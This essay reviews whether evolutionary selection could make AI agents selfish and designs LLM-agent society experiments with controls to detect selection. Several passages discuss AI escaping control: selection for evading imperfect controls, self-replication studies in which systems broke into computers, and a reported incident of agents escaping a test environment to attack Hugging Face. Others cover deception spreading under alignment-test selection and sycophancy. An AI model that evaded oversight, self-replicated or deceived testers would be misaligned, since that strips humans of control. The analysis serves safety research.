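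The link between what training rewards and how a model behaves in the simulation can be loose, because all of a model's replies depend on the same weights. Training on one kind of reply can change other kinds, whereas in a population where offspring copy their parents, one deceptive seller's success leaves the honest sellers' offspring as honest as before. El and Zou cite work by Betley and colleagues in which models trained on a narrow set of unsafe examples also behaved harmfully in unrelated situations. A model might therefore attack its neighbours in a simulated world even though nobody rewarded it for attacking.

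Training also differs from natural selection in where new variants come from. Mutations arise regardless of whether they will be useful, but a training procedure calculates which changes to the weights should raise the score. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares natural selection with two other ways AI systems could improve, which are inheriting what a system has learned and making changes that the system itself generates and selects. Natural selection can be extremely slow while the better-adapted lineage is rare. When learning works well, inheriting it is faster, and self-generated changes are faster still. This speed does not correct a mistaken objective, so if the scoring accidentally favours selfish replies, training can produce a selfish model far sooner than natural selection could.

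### Selection by companies and users

Once developers release a model, its spread depends on whether people use it, copy it and build on it. Hendrycks argues that competition turns these choices into natural selection, since they satisfy Lewontin's conditions. He claims that selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish systems, meaning ones that pursue their own interests with little regard for humans. He accepts that evolution sometimes produces cooperation, for example among relatives, but doubts that it will do so in AI development.

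On this view, one careful developer cannot prevent the outcome, because its systems would lose to less scrupulous ones built elsewhere. People would also have less influence over which designs spread as companies handed more decisions to AI to keep up. Hendrycks adds that selection could work quickly, because its effect depends on the number of generations, and software could go through many in minutes.

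Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's minimal conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They take from Godfrey-Smith the idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the most Darwinian cases, offspring inherit from one or a few parents, and variations are mostly small. AI engineers, by contrast, make large changes on purpose, foresee some of the effects, and borrow ideas from competitors. Borrowing weakens the inheritance that selection depends on, because if every company adopts the same successful methods, a new model may resemble its rivals about as much as its own predecessor.

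Boudry and Friederich compare the result to domestication. Breeders may compete fiercely with one another and still produce docile animals, because they select for docility. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees that people select AI systems for usefulness, and predicts that this will make the systems sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear. It says the main danger is that such systems reinforce people's unrealistic beliefs.

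El and Zou's results make domestication look less reassuring. The simulated customers acted as breeders, since their preferences decided what the model learned, yet the model usually became less truthful towards them. Breeders can select only for what they can see. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) models this problem with a population of beliefs. Each belief has a score on an alignment test and a separate true value, its actual effect. Repeated selection by test score can cause deceptive beliefs to take over the population. The simulation shows that this is mathematically possible, but it cannot show how often it happens to real models.

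### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. They argue that selfish replication in ecosystems reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple systems.

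One of their examples is Tierra, in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there, although the programs had no human writing to imitate and nobody rewarded parasitism. Selection can therefore produce selfishness in software, which makes Tierra a useful contrast with societies of language-model agents.

Müller and his co-authors also doubt that breeding will keep AI safe. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an account of the paper from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, farmers bred animals for traits that did not affect people's ability to control them, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may help a system to escape control. Imperfect attempts at control would then favour systems that evade them, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. The danger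 does not require great intelligence or anything like a selfish motive. The rabies virus has no brain but manipulates its hosts, and software that copied itself efficiently could use up resources that people need.

The two sides also disagree about what follows from many people selecting at once. Müller and his co-authors point out that anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. Even if the original company selects for docility, later platforms may select for engagement or for getting past filters. Boudry replies that crops and dogs also had thousands of independent breeders, whose varied tastes led to varied breeds. If a model bred to hold users' attention does harm, he attributes the harm to the breeder's wish for profit.

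The Price equation applies in the same way whether a model leaves more copies because customers like it or because it can copy itself. In either case, a tendency to exploit others can spread if it is heritable and makes copying more likely. But which tendencies make copying more likely depends on how the model is copied. Customers can reject a model that they catch exploiting them, while a program that copies itself can spread without their approval.

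Boudry restated his case in a letter to the same journal, arguing that the paper had overstated how close a dangerous Darwinian regime is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in July, in *Reply to Boudry*, that even breeding can go wrong, because testers see only a system's behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry grants this risk but notes that breeders worked from outward traits for millennia before anyone understood genetics. That precedent is less reassuring for rare faults, because a breeder cannot select against a fault that no animal has yet shown.

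### Who controls copying

Both sides agree that AI systems that reproduce without human supervision would be dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The two sides disagree mainly about how close such systems are. The website Human Progress defines domestication as human control over reproduction and treats house cats as a partial case. AI could also be a partial case, with people controlling only some of the copying. For this reason, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want measurable thresholds so that regulators can tell when a system is evolvable enough to need controls.

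The Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that improves coding agents, is an example of evolution under human control. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests that version on programming tasks. The agents vary, and their descendants inherit the changes. Müller and his co-authors see this as a step towards an ecosystem, while Boudry points out that humans chose the tests that determine which agents have descendants. Boudry's reading better describes who controls copying at present.

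Tests of self-replication measure whether an AI system can get a working copy of itself running. Müller and colleagues cite one study in which systems did this without explicit prompting and another in which systems broke into other computers to do it. They acknowledge that the ability did not result from evolution, but warn that it makes an ecosystem possible.

Copying alone is not enough for selection, because exact copies do not vary. Boudry and Friederich count most computer viruses as marginal cases of evolution for this reason. Evidence of an ecosystem would have to include copies that persist outside human control and have heritable differences that affect how fast they spread.

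Readers of Boudry's essay raised a more recent case. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One reader argued that the line between domesticated and feral AI had collapsed. The incident shows that people can lose control over what agents do, but developers can still control which models have successors, because they can retrain or withdraw a model after such an attack.

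Boudry thinks selection currently works against deception, because companies retrain models they catch deceiving people. He also cites a finding that newer models score better on alignment tests. We would expect safer models to score better, but in Eicher's simulation, selection by test scores can also spread deceptive beliefs, so better scores alone cannot show whether selection is working against deception.

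Even without human control, selection need not favour complete selfishness. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI systems whose reproduction depends partly on human support. Helping humans means a lineage makes fewer copies at first, but it preserves that support. Selection can therefore favour a mixture of helpful and self-directed behaviour, because the mixture grows fastest in the long run.

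A lineage that mixes self-directed and helpful systems can outgrow a lineage of either kind alone, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose good and bad years alternate. Self-directed systems triple in good years and fall to a fifth in bad ones, while helpful systems grow by 20% in good years and hold steady in bad ones. A purely self-directed lineage is multiplied by 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 every two years, so it dies out. A purely helpful one is multiplied by 1.2. A lineage split evenly between the two kinds every year is multiplied by 2.1 × 0.6 = 1.26. Under other conditions, the fastest-growing lineage in the model has no helpful members.

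### What this history can explain about a simulation

Selection among companies' models could explain why a selfish model was available to a researcher. If users had preferred selfish models, a researcher who picked a popular model would be more likely to get a selfish one. In Sober's terms, this explains why the researcher has this model rather than another, but not why this model is selfish. But if its developers had built it by revising an earlier model that succeeded because it was selfish, Neander would say that success also helps explain why the new model is selfish.

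Supporting either claim requires knowing, for each of many models, which model it was derived from, how selfish it was on the same test, how widely it spread, and whether its selfishness affected its spread. An experiment that finds GPT-4o attacking its neighbours provides only one measurement of one model. The effect of training is easier to study. A researcher could run the same simulation with a model before and after reward-based training and compare how often the agents attack at the first step.

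Selection outside the simulation cannot by itself explain a change during a run, because the history behind the weights is the same at every step. If agents attack in 10% of decisions at step 1 and in 40% at step 100, that history may help explain why the rate starts at 10% and not zero, but something else must have contributed to the rise.

The model's training history can still affect how the agents respond to whatever changed during the run. Training might have given one model a tendency to attack when food runs out and another a tendency to share, so that the same shortage makes only the first society more violent. Similarly, selection explains why birds like Mayr's warbler respond to autumn weather by leaving, while the cold air explains why this one left on 25 August. If the simulation kept training the model as it ran, the weights at step 100 would differ from those at step 1, and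 training could explain some of the rise.

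## How to build a society in which selfishness could be selected

Most agent societies would need only modest changes for selection to act in them. The program has to give agents different instructions, let successful agents pass theirs on, and run for many generations. Several researchers have built societies that work this way. Selfishness took over in some and usually died out in others, so making selection possible does not determine whether it will favor selfishness.

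### What the agents inherit

The easiest trait to make heritable is a short label. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis and colleagues simulate 512 users who imitate peers with higher payoffs. A user copies a peer's model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and attitude (Selfish or Collective). That makes six combinations, and the researchers can track the share of each. The drawback is that nothing outside the six can evolve. Each model wrote 512 strategies per attitude for each game before the simulation began, and a user who changes combination receives a random strategy from the matching set. Users therefore cannot copy an unusually successful selfish strategy itself, only its combination of model and attitude.

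Describing each agent in a sentence allows more variety. In *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior*, Suzuki and Arita (2024) gave each of 30 agents a personality description of about ten words, such as "Open to team efforts, but self-interest frequently overrides collective goals." The agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A small Llama 2 model read each description and chose a move for each of the 16 possible histories of the last two rounds. The program stored these moves and reused them for every agent with the same description.

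Storing the answers makes inheritance more reliable. When Suzuki and Arita gave the model the same description 50 times, middling descriptions sometimes produced cooperation and sometimes defection. Storage ensures that a child that inherits its parent's description without mutation plays exactly as its parent did, when otherwise the two could have behaved quite differently. The drawback is that one chance set of answers stays attached to a description for the rest of the run.

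Newcomers can also inherit from several agents at once. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes a ten-generation experiment in which six newcomers read the strategies and scores of all six survivors before writing their own strategies. Selection can affect what the newcomers write, because different survivors would have given them different strategies to read. But all six newcomers read the same texts, so any differences among them come from random sampling. A researcher cannot check whether selfish parents have selfish offspring, because every newcomer has the same parents. Giving each newcomer only one parent's strategy would solve this.

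### How new variants arise

Willis and colleagues give each inherited choice a 0.25% chance per generation of being replaced by a random alternative. These replacements cannot favour selfishness, because a Selfish user is as likely to become Collective as the reverse, and they cannot introduce new options.

Suzuki and Arita have the language model reword a description in 5% of births, or about 1.5 times per generation. The program tells the model to shift the tone towards either cooperation or selfishness, chosen at random. The rewording can create descriptions that no founder had. However, even though the two instructions are given equally often, the model might make a larger change when asked for selfishness than when asked for cooperation.

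Vallinder and Hughes use no separate mutation step, because newcomers rewrite the advice they read. This is closest to how agents might pass on strategies in practice, but it lets the model's own biases affect every copy. In the best-scoring run of each model, GPT-4o newcomers were often less generous than the survivors who advised them, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet newcomers were often more generous. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that such a bias may explain part of the difference between the two models, and propose testing this by placing new agents in a population that stays the same.

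A designer can test for this bias before starting a run. The designer has the model rewrite a few hundred instructions, without selecting among the results, and compares how selfishly agents act under the original and rewritten instructions. If average selfishness changes, the rewriting prompt needs to be revised.

### Who gets copied

If agents reproduce by gathering food, as in Sugarscape, selection follows from the rules of the world, so the result is informative about that world. But births may be rare, and a good starting position can matter more than anything an agent inherits.

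Selection is faster when only the top-scoring half of the agents is kept, as in Vallinder and Hughes. If a quarter of the agents were selfish and all of them finished in the top half, they would make up half of the survivors after one cut.

This rule also selects agents by their rank rather than their absolute wealth. In the Donor Game that these agents play, a gift takes x units from the donor and gives the recipient 2x, so the donor loses 3x relative to the recipient. An agent can therefore improve its chance of survival by giving nothing, even if everyone would be richer in a generous society. Suzuki and Arita use a gentler rule, in which an agent's expected number of offspring is proportional to its average payoff.

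Willis and colleagues use imitation instead. Each user looks at one random peer and copies it with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(π_peer − π_own)))

Here π is a payoff on a scale from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly payoffs affect copying. With β = 1, a user copies an equally successful peer half of the time, and one that is ahead by 0.1 about 52% of the time. Raising β to 4 increases the 52% to 60%. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) also uses imitation between pairs of agents and reports that its society reproduces the dynamics of earlier mathematical models.

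Designers also have to decide which agents compete with one another to be copied. If agents play in groups and share a common pot, free-riders earn more than contributors within each group, because everyone receives the same share but only contributors put anything in. A program that picks parents separately within each group will therefore favour free-riders, however much contributors help one another. Contributors can spread only if groups with many contributors supply more of the next generation, so the program has to compare payoffs across the whole population.

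### Population size, generations and cost

Larger populations make selection easier to distinguish from luck. Suppose one selfish agent appears in a population of N, its offspring inherit its selfishness exactly, and selfish agents are w times as likely as others to be copied. In the Moran process, a standard model in which one agent is copied at each step and replaces a random agent, selfishness takes over the whole population with probability

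(1 − 1/w) / (1 − 1/w^N)

A heritable variant that starts in one agent and gives no reproductive advantage has a 1/N chance of spreading to an entire population of N agents. In a population of 12, a 10% advantage raises that chance from 8% to 13%, and a researcher would need hundreds of runs to detect the difference. In a population of 100, the same advantage raises it from 1% to 9%, which a few dozen runs could reveal.

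The cost of running a model limits both numbers. A run of Vallinder and Hughes' experiment cost about $10 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they ran each model five times. Willis and colleagues avoided most of this cost by having each model write its strategies as code. They could then simulate 2,000 generations of 512 users, 100 times over, without calling a model again. But their agents cannot talk, and they cannot respond to anything the code does not cover.

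### What the agents know

Agents need to know the payoffs of a game to play it sensibly, but they do not need to know how the program chooses parents. Vallinder and Hughes tell their agents both. In the system prompt, they give each agent the goal of maximising its own units and say that the best-performing half will survive. A newcomer might read this and decide to give little, whatever its advisers did. Its selfishness would then come from the prompt rather than from selection, even though the society meets all the conditions for selection.

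Telling agents that poor performers will be replaced makes the experiment more realistic, since future AI agents may know that users do this. But the agents may then start acting on the rule directly, which makes the effect of selection harder to isolate. Willis and colleagues describe the game in full when asking for strategies but do not mention that users will imitate one another. Running a society with and without a sentence about survival in the prompt would show how much it matters.

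People may respond less to such information than language models do. *Assortment, but not knowledge of assortment, affects cooperation and individual success* reports that grouping people with similar tendencies changed how much they cooperated, but telling them about the grouping did not.

### When selection favours contributors

Selection can also work against selfishness in the public-goods game. Each of n players either puts one unit into a pot or keeps it. The program multiplies the pot by r, a number between 1 and n, and divides the result equally among all players. A contributed unit returns only r/n to the player who gave it, so each player does better by keeping it.

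In a well-mixed population, where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, free-riders earn the most and take over, according to *Freedom to choose between public resources promotes cooperation*. The outcome can change if contributors tend to meet other contributors.

Let p_C be the probability that a contributor's co-player contributes, and p_F the probability that a free-rider's co-player does. Each player has n − 1 co-players, so the average payoffs are

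contributor: (r/n)[1 + (n − 1)p_C]

free-rider: 1 + (r/n)(n − 1)p_F

Contributors do better if the first expression exceeds the second. Writing a for p_C − p_F and rearranging gives

(r/n)(n − 1)a > 1 − r/n

a > (n − r) / [r(n − 1)]

The variable *a* measures assortment, the biologists' term for a tendency of like to meet like. The left-hand side of the first inequality is the total benefit to the contributor's co-players, multiplied by *a*. The right-hand side is the cost of contributing minus the contributor's own share of the return. The inequality has the same form as Hamilton's rule, which *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation* states for relatives. Under that rule, cooperation spreads if its cost is less than the benefit to the recipient multiplied by the relatedness of the two.

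With r = 2, the threshold is 0.33 (2/6) in groups of 4 and 0.49 (62/126) in groups of 64, and it approaches 0.5 as groups grow. The table shows the average payoffs at two levels of assortment.

| Group size | How often co-players contribute | Contributor earns | Free-rider earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% for both (a = 0) | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 70% for contributors, 30% for free-riders (a = 0.4) | 1.55 | 1.45 |
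| 64 | 50% for both (a = 0) | 1.02 | 1.98 |
| 64 | 70% for contributors, 30% for free-riders (a = 0.4) | 1.41 | 1.59 |

An assortment of 0.4 is enough for contributors to win in groups of 4 but not in groups of 64.

The derivation assumes that players always contribute or never do. If they contribute some of the time, a becomes the difference in how often the two types' co-players contribute, divided by the difference in how often the types themselves contribute. Suppose Collective agents contribute in 70% of rounds and Selfish agents in 10%. In groups of 4, Collective agents then earn more only if their co-players contribute at least 20 percentage points more often than Selfish agents' co-players do. In groups of 64, the difference must be about 30 points.

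Assortment can arise in several ways. A newborn placed next to its parent will often have relatives as neighbours. A network can keep the same agents in contact, and deCurto and deZarza (2026) found that the shape of the network affected how much agents cooperated in societies of up to 80 language-model agents. Agents can also respond to what others have done. *Social niche construction and evolutionary transitions in individuality* quotes Godfrey-Smith's summary that the familiar explanations of altruism are all ways of making like accompany like.

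### Groups of four and groups of 64

Willis and colleagues tested both group sizes in three games, with 20 rounds per game. In their public-goods game, r was 2. In the Collective Risk Dilemma, all players receive a benefit if at least half contribute. In the Common Pool Resource game, players harvest a stock that regrows unless they take too much. The table gives the share of Collective users over the last 100 generations, along with welfare, which is scaled from 0% for the lowest total payoff the game allows to 100% for the highest.

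| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Selfish users clearly won in the large groups, and Collective users may have persisted only because mutation kept reintroducing them. If q is the Collective share and g is the payoff advantage of Selfish users, imitation lowers q by about q(1 − q)βg/2 per generation, and mutation raises it by 0.0025(1 − 2q). With β = 1, the two balance at the observed 11% if g is about 0.04. The same g predicts 29% at β = 0.25 and 3% at β = 4. Willis and colleagues observed 23% and 4%, so mutation and a small, steady disadvantage for Collective users account for most of the pattern.

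Willis and colleagues attribute the higher Collective shares in groups of four to group selection. By chance, some small groups consist entirely of Collective users, and those groups do well. But the program forms groups at random, so a Collective user is no more likely than a Selfish one to be placed with Collective users. In a population of 512, it is less likely by 1/511, because it cannot be its own co-player. The average payoffs in the derivation above already include these lucky groups, and contributors still do worse.

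Two of the study's robustness checks also count against the idea that lucky groupings helped Collective users in the public-goods game. Playing 16 games per generation instead of 4 should have averaged out much of the luck, but their share stayed at 40%. Their share also fell when selection was stronger, from 53% at β = 0.25, close to the 50% that mutation alone would produce, to 18% at β = 4. Selection therefore seems to have worked against the Collective attitude in small groups too, though much less strongly.

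A more likely reason for the weaker opposition is that agents respond to one another. The most typical Selfish strategy from Gemini begins by free-riding, then sometimes contributes if at least half of the group did so in the previous round. One Collective user can often bring a group of four up to that threshold, but very rarely a group of 64. In small groups, contributing therefore leads others to contribute more, which raises the ratio on which the condition depends. *Altruism Can Proliferate through Population Viscosity despite High Random Gene Flow* reports a related result for players who keep contributing only if enough others do. These players need less relatedness to spread when they play more rounds.

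The label an agent inherits can also be a poor guide to its behavior. In the common-pool game with groups of four, Selfish users made up 88% of the population at β = 4, nearly all of them running on Gemini, yet welfare reached 94%. A researcher who counted only labels would have reported that selfishness had spread, even though the agents managed the resource almost as well as possible.

### Retaliation between pairs

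Aggressive agents usually lose when each agent can retaliate against the one that exploited it. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested this with four models in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, following a 2025 method by Willis and colleagues. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. Populations of 12 agents then went through a Moran process until one attitude took over, with 500 runs per condition. Without selection, an attitude's chance of taking over would equal its starting share.

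The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over when the models received a direct description of the game. In the conditions with noise, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed.

| Model | One third aggressive at the start | One third aggressive, with noise | Two thirds aggressive | Two thirds aggressive, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
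| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| Expected by chance | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

Every figure is below what chance would give, which suggests that selection worked against aggression. Aggression was a disadvantage because aggressive agents running on GPT-5.4 Mini earned about 1.1 points per round from cooperative ones, which stopped cooperating after being exploited, while cooperative agents earned 3 points per round from one another.

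Retaliation thus produces assortment even when partners meet at random. With equal numbers of partners from each of the three attitudes, partners cooperated about 66% of the time with a cooperative GPT-5.4 Mini agent and about 2% of the time with an aggressive one.

Noise weakens this advantage, because a cooperative agent may retaliate against a move that its partner never intended. With two other prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive strategies took over in 73% and 77% of noisy runs that began with an aggressive majority. In the same condition, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 70% with one prompt, and none of the other nine combinations of model and prompt exceeded 67%. These results all depend on one set of 75 strategies for each model and prompt, so a new set could give different figures.

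Zúñiga Bolívar notes an apparent conflict with the poor outcomes in Willis and colleagues' larger society, and asks whether the selection rule or the population size explains it. The number of agents that play together may matter more than either. Willis and colleagues kept the rule and the population of 512 fixed, but welfare in the public-goods game fell from 65% to 4% when groups grew from 4 to 64. An agent in a pair can punish the one that cheated it, whereas withholding a contribution in an anonymous group of 64 hurts everyone equally.

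### Reputation

Agents in Vallinder and Hughes' Donor Game never meet the same partner twice, so they cannot retaliate directly. A donor sees what the recipient gave in its last turn as donor, what that recipient's partner had given before, and so on for up to three steps. Generous agents can then receive more because strangers know their record.

Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous on average over the ten generations, while all five GPT-4o societies became slightly less so. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no clear trend. Whether cooperation grew among Claude agents depended on the first generation. In the three runs where it grew, the founders gave away 50% to 54% of their resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two runs where it did not. Cooperation among Claude agents grew less when donors could see only one step back, which supports the idea that reputation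 helped.

The evidence for selection itself is weaker. Survivors had been more generous than the discarded agents in six generations of the best Claude run, but in only two of the best GPT-4o run. Six generations out of at most ten is close to what chance would produce, and Vallinder and Hughes call the effect quite weak. GPT-4o's decline fits selection for meanness, but it also fits newcomers rewriting the advice to be less generous.

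### Evolved overuse without a language model

Selection for overuse succeeded in a simpler simulation. Stevenson (2021), in *Dynamics of Wealth Inequality in Simple Artificial Societies*, used a version of Sugarscape whose agents follow fixed rules. They move to the richest cell in view, eat, and sometimes reproduce. The agents differed only in how likely they were to reproduce in each cycle and how much food each birth used up. The founders' values were spread evenly across the allowed range.

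Selection quickly drove both values to the limits that gave the fastest reproduction. When Stevenson restricted the range to keep the population stable, the agents ended up with a 10% chance of giving birth per cycle and no birth cost. The roughly 859 agents had a total wealth of 504 units of food, compared with about 16,254 in one of the societies where he had fixed slower reproduction. When he lifted the restriction, reproduction became even faster and the population fluctuated chaotically.

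Although no agent attacked or stole, fast reproduction was selfish in the biologist's sense because it gave a parent more descendants and left less food for everyone. Newborns appeared next to their parents, which would tend to create some assortment. This assortment was not enough to prevent overuse of the food, perhaps because agents could move up to six cells per cycle and relatives who stayed close competed for the same food.

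Anyone planning a society of language-model agents can first test a rule-based version, which takes little compute. The designer hard-codes one raider and one sharer and lets them reproduce. If raiders cannot spread even when their offspring copy them perfectly, raiding carries no reproductive advantage in that world, and adding a language model is unlikely to help them.

### Populations that swing between cooperation and selfishness

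The spread of selfishness can reverse. Suzuki and Arita ran their society of agents with inherited personality descriptions 15 times, for 1,000 generations each. On average, 31% of moves were cooperative, but the rate varied widely over time within individual runs. In the run they describe in detail, cooperation stayed near 5% until about generation 300, then rose to about 55% within 50 generations. It peaked at 75% around generation 850 and had fallen to 15% by about generation 900.

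The fall came after a new description appeared, "Prioritizes personal success and growth at all costs." An agent can profit by exploiting a society of cooperators, but once most agents are selfish there is little left to exploit. Selection would have appeared to favour cooperation if this run had stopped at generation 850, and the opposite if it had stopped 50 generations later.

Network structure seems to affect the size of these swings. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, 50 GPT-4o agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma on networks of different shapes. Their strategies were prompts in English, French or Hindi, which the program copied and mutated over 100 generations. Cooperation lasted in all three languages and was highest in scale-free networks, where a few agents have many contacts and most have few. It oscillated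 most when every agent was connected to every other or all were connected through one central agent.

French-language populations were the most volatile, and Hindi ones drifted towards defection. In most network shapes, agents that cooperated more also had higher fitness. If this was also true of the Hindi populations, selection favoured cooperation there, and the drift must have come from transmission. For example, the model may have tended to make Hindi prompts less cooperative when it mutated them.

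Language can also change behaviour without inheritance. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) describes ten-round public-goods games in which cooperation tended to start higher and fall more gradually in English than in Vietnamese. A study that evolves prompts in several languages therefore needs to compare the founders' behaviour in each language before attributing later differences to evolution.

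### Supplied selfishness and new selfishness

If the designers put selfish agents into a society, selection can explain why those agents became common or rare, but not where their selfishness came from. The studies differ in whether the designers did this.

| Study | Where the selfish variants came from | What selection could change |
|---|---|---|
| Stevenson | The founders' range of birth parameters, set by the designer | The share of each value |
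| Willis and colleagues | A Selfish attitude that the designers put in the prompt | The shares of six combinations of model and attitude |
| Zúñiga Bolívar | An aggressive attitude that the designer put in the prompt | Which of three attitudes took over |
| Suzuki and Arita | Selfish founders, and an instruction to make some mutations more selfish | The share of each description, and which new wordings later ones built on |
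| Vallinder and Hughes | Strategies the model wrote itself, under a prompt to maximise its own units | The share of mean strategies, and the advice newcomers built on |
| *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* | Evolving prompts; the abstract does not state whether any founders were selfish | The share of each prompt, and which prompts later ones built on |

Vallinder and Hughes come closest to a society in which selfishness arises during the run. They did not seed a selfish type, and GPT-4o's strategies became less generous as the model rewrote them. For example, a first-generation agent planned to start by donating 20% of its resources, and a tenth-generation agent planned to start with 6%. But they had instructed the model from the start to maximise its own units, which already favoured less generous strategies.

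Supplying selfish variants is reasonable to test whether they can spread. A test of whether selection can build up selfishness that nobody supplied should start all founders with an instruction that leads them to contribute. The rewriting prompt should ask for a small change without mentioning selfishness or cooperation. More selfish instructions may then appear by accident, and selection can make them common enough for further changes to accumulate.

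A good test would be a society of 100 agents playing a public-goods game in groups of four. Each newcomer copies one parent's instruction, with a 5% chance that the model rewrites it. The program chooses parents from the whole population in proportion to their payoffs. Agents play each game once and keep no memory, so they cannot retaliate. With r = 2, the assortment threshold is 0.33.

The designer can set assortment directly. The program can fill half of the groups with agents that share an instruction, choosing each shared instruction in proportion to how common it is, and fill the other half at random. Assortment is then 0.5, and selection should remove instructions that lead to free-riding. If the program fills only a fifth of the groups with matching agents, assortment is 0.2 and those same instructions should spread. The prompts need not mention how groups form, so the two societies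 can use the same model, founders' instructions and rewriting prompt.

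## What evidence would show that selection occurred

Suppose a society built on this plan becomes more selfish over 50 generations. Selection could be the cause, since the program copies instructions and most parents are successful agents. But the model that rewrites the instructions may tend to make them more selfish, a few selfish families may have been lucky, or all the agents may be reacting to a more crowded world. Eight tests help rule out these alternatives.

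| Test | Result that favours selection | Explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Give parents and offspring the same task, with no memories and equal resources | Offspring resemble their own parents more than they resemble other agents | Families behave alike because they share wealth, territory or neighbours |
| Count each agent's copies | Agents with a more selfish disposition leave more | Selfishness brings wealth or long life but no extra descendants |
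| Pick parents at random (a neutral control) | Selfishness rises less, or not at all | Rewriting makes instructions more selfish by itself (copying bias) |
| Repeat the run | Selfishness rises on average across runs | Drift |
| Reverse the payoffs | Selfishness falls, or rises less | Selfishness grows whichever agents reproduce |
| Add one selfish agent to a restrained society | Its descendants take over more often than those of a restrained newcomer | All agents became selfish in response to the same conditions |
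| Test descendants beside stored founders | Descendants are more selfish in the same situation | The world changed and the agents did not |
| Calculate the Price terms from the log | Parents with more copies have more selfish offspring | Copying or circumstances caused most of the change |

A claim that selection made agents selfish needs at least the first four kinds of evidence. The others guard against mistakes in those four and show how much of the change selection caused.

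### Parents and offspring in the same situation

To find out whether a difference between populations is inherited, biologists raise animals from each population in the same environment, called a common garden. One generation may not be enough, because the environment of parents and grandparents can still affect the young. For *Copepod life history evolution under high‐ and low‐food regimes*, researchers therefore took mothers from cultures with plentiful or scarce food and reared their descendants under the same conditions for two generations.

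A common garden experiment for agents tests them all in the same fixed set of described situations. The researcher copies each agent out of the world and deletes the notes it made during its life, but must keep any text it received from its parent at birth, since that text may carry the trait. The researcher then gives every copy the same energy and neighbours and presents each with the same choices many times.

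Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2026) built such a test in *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators* for agents that bargain over a patent, a territory and a staffing decision. Every agent ran on the same Gemini model but had its own system prompt. Each responded to eight scripted situations 48 times, and the researchers recorded how often it claimed each item or accepted an offer.

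They then made children from one agent's prompt and a few replies from a second agent, the donor. They scored each child's behaviour from 0 (like the first agent) to 1 (like the donor). In one method, the model was told to rewrite the whole prompt and take over a set percentage of the donor's behaviour. The typical child still scored 0.30 when that percentage was zero, and 0.39 when the model could not see the donor's replies at all. Asking for 30% moved the child only 0.10 further than asking for 0%. A method that kept the original prompt and added short rules drawn from the donor's replies moved the child by 0.33.

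Without the zero-percent comparison, most of the resemblance produced by rewriting would have looked like inheritance. A study of selfishness needs a similar baseline.

### Counting copies

To count copies, the program has to record the parent of every new agent. Selfishness should be measured with the standard task rather than by counting attacks, because agents that live longer have more time to attack and to reproduce. The number of attacks would therefore be correlated with the number of offspring even if attacking had no effect on reproduction.

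A lucky start next to the food can create the same kind of link. Randomly reassigning instructions to starting positions for each run prevents the link from appearing consistently.

### Picking parents at random

A neutral control keeps births, deaths and copying but removes any advantage. Artificial-life researchers have used such controls for decades. In *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998) added one to Echo, John Holland's simulation of simple agents that fight, trade and mate. Each Echo run had a "neutral shadow", a list of genotypes with no environment. Whenever an agent was born in Echo, a random member of the shadow reproduced, with the same mutation rate, and whenever an agent died, a random member was removed.

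When agents rarely interacted and needed few resources to stay alive, genotypes lasted about as long in Echo as in its shadow, even though Echo's agents fought, reproduced and passed on genes. Genotypes lasted clearly longer in Echo only when agents interacted often, needed more resources to stay alive and had a moderate mutation rate. At a mutation rate near zero, Echo usually held a single genotype, so there was no variation to select from. At a rate near one, almost every child differed from its parent, so no genotype lasted long enough to spread.

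A society of language-model agents can also have a shadow, in the form of a list of instructions. At each birth in the real run, the program picks a random instruction from the list and has the model rewrite it with the usual prompt. This would take fairly little computation, because the researcher only has to run the rewriting and test the results on the standard task, without simulating the shadow's world.

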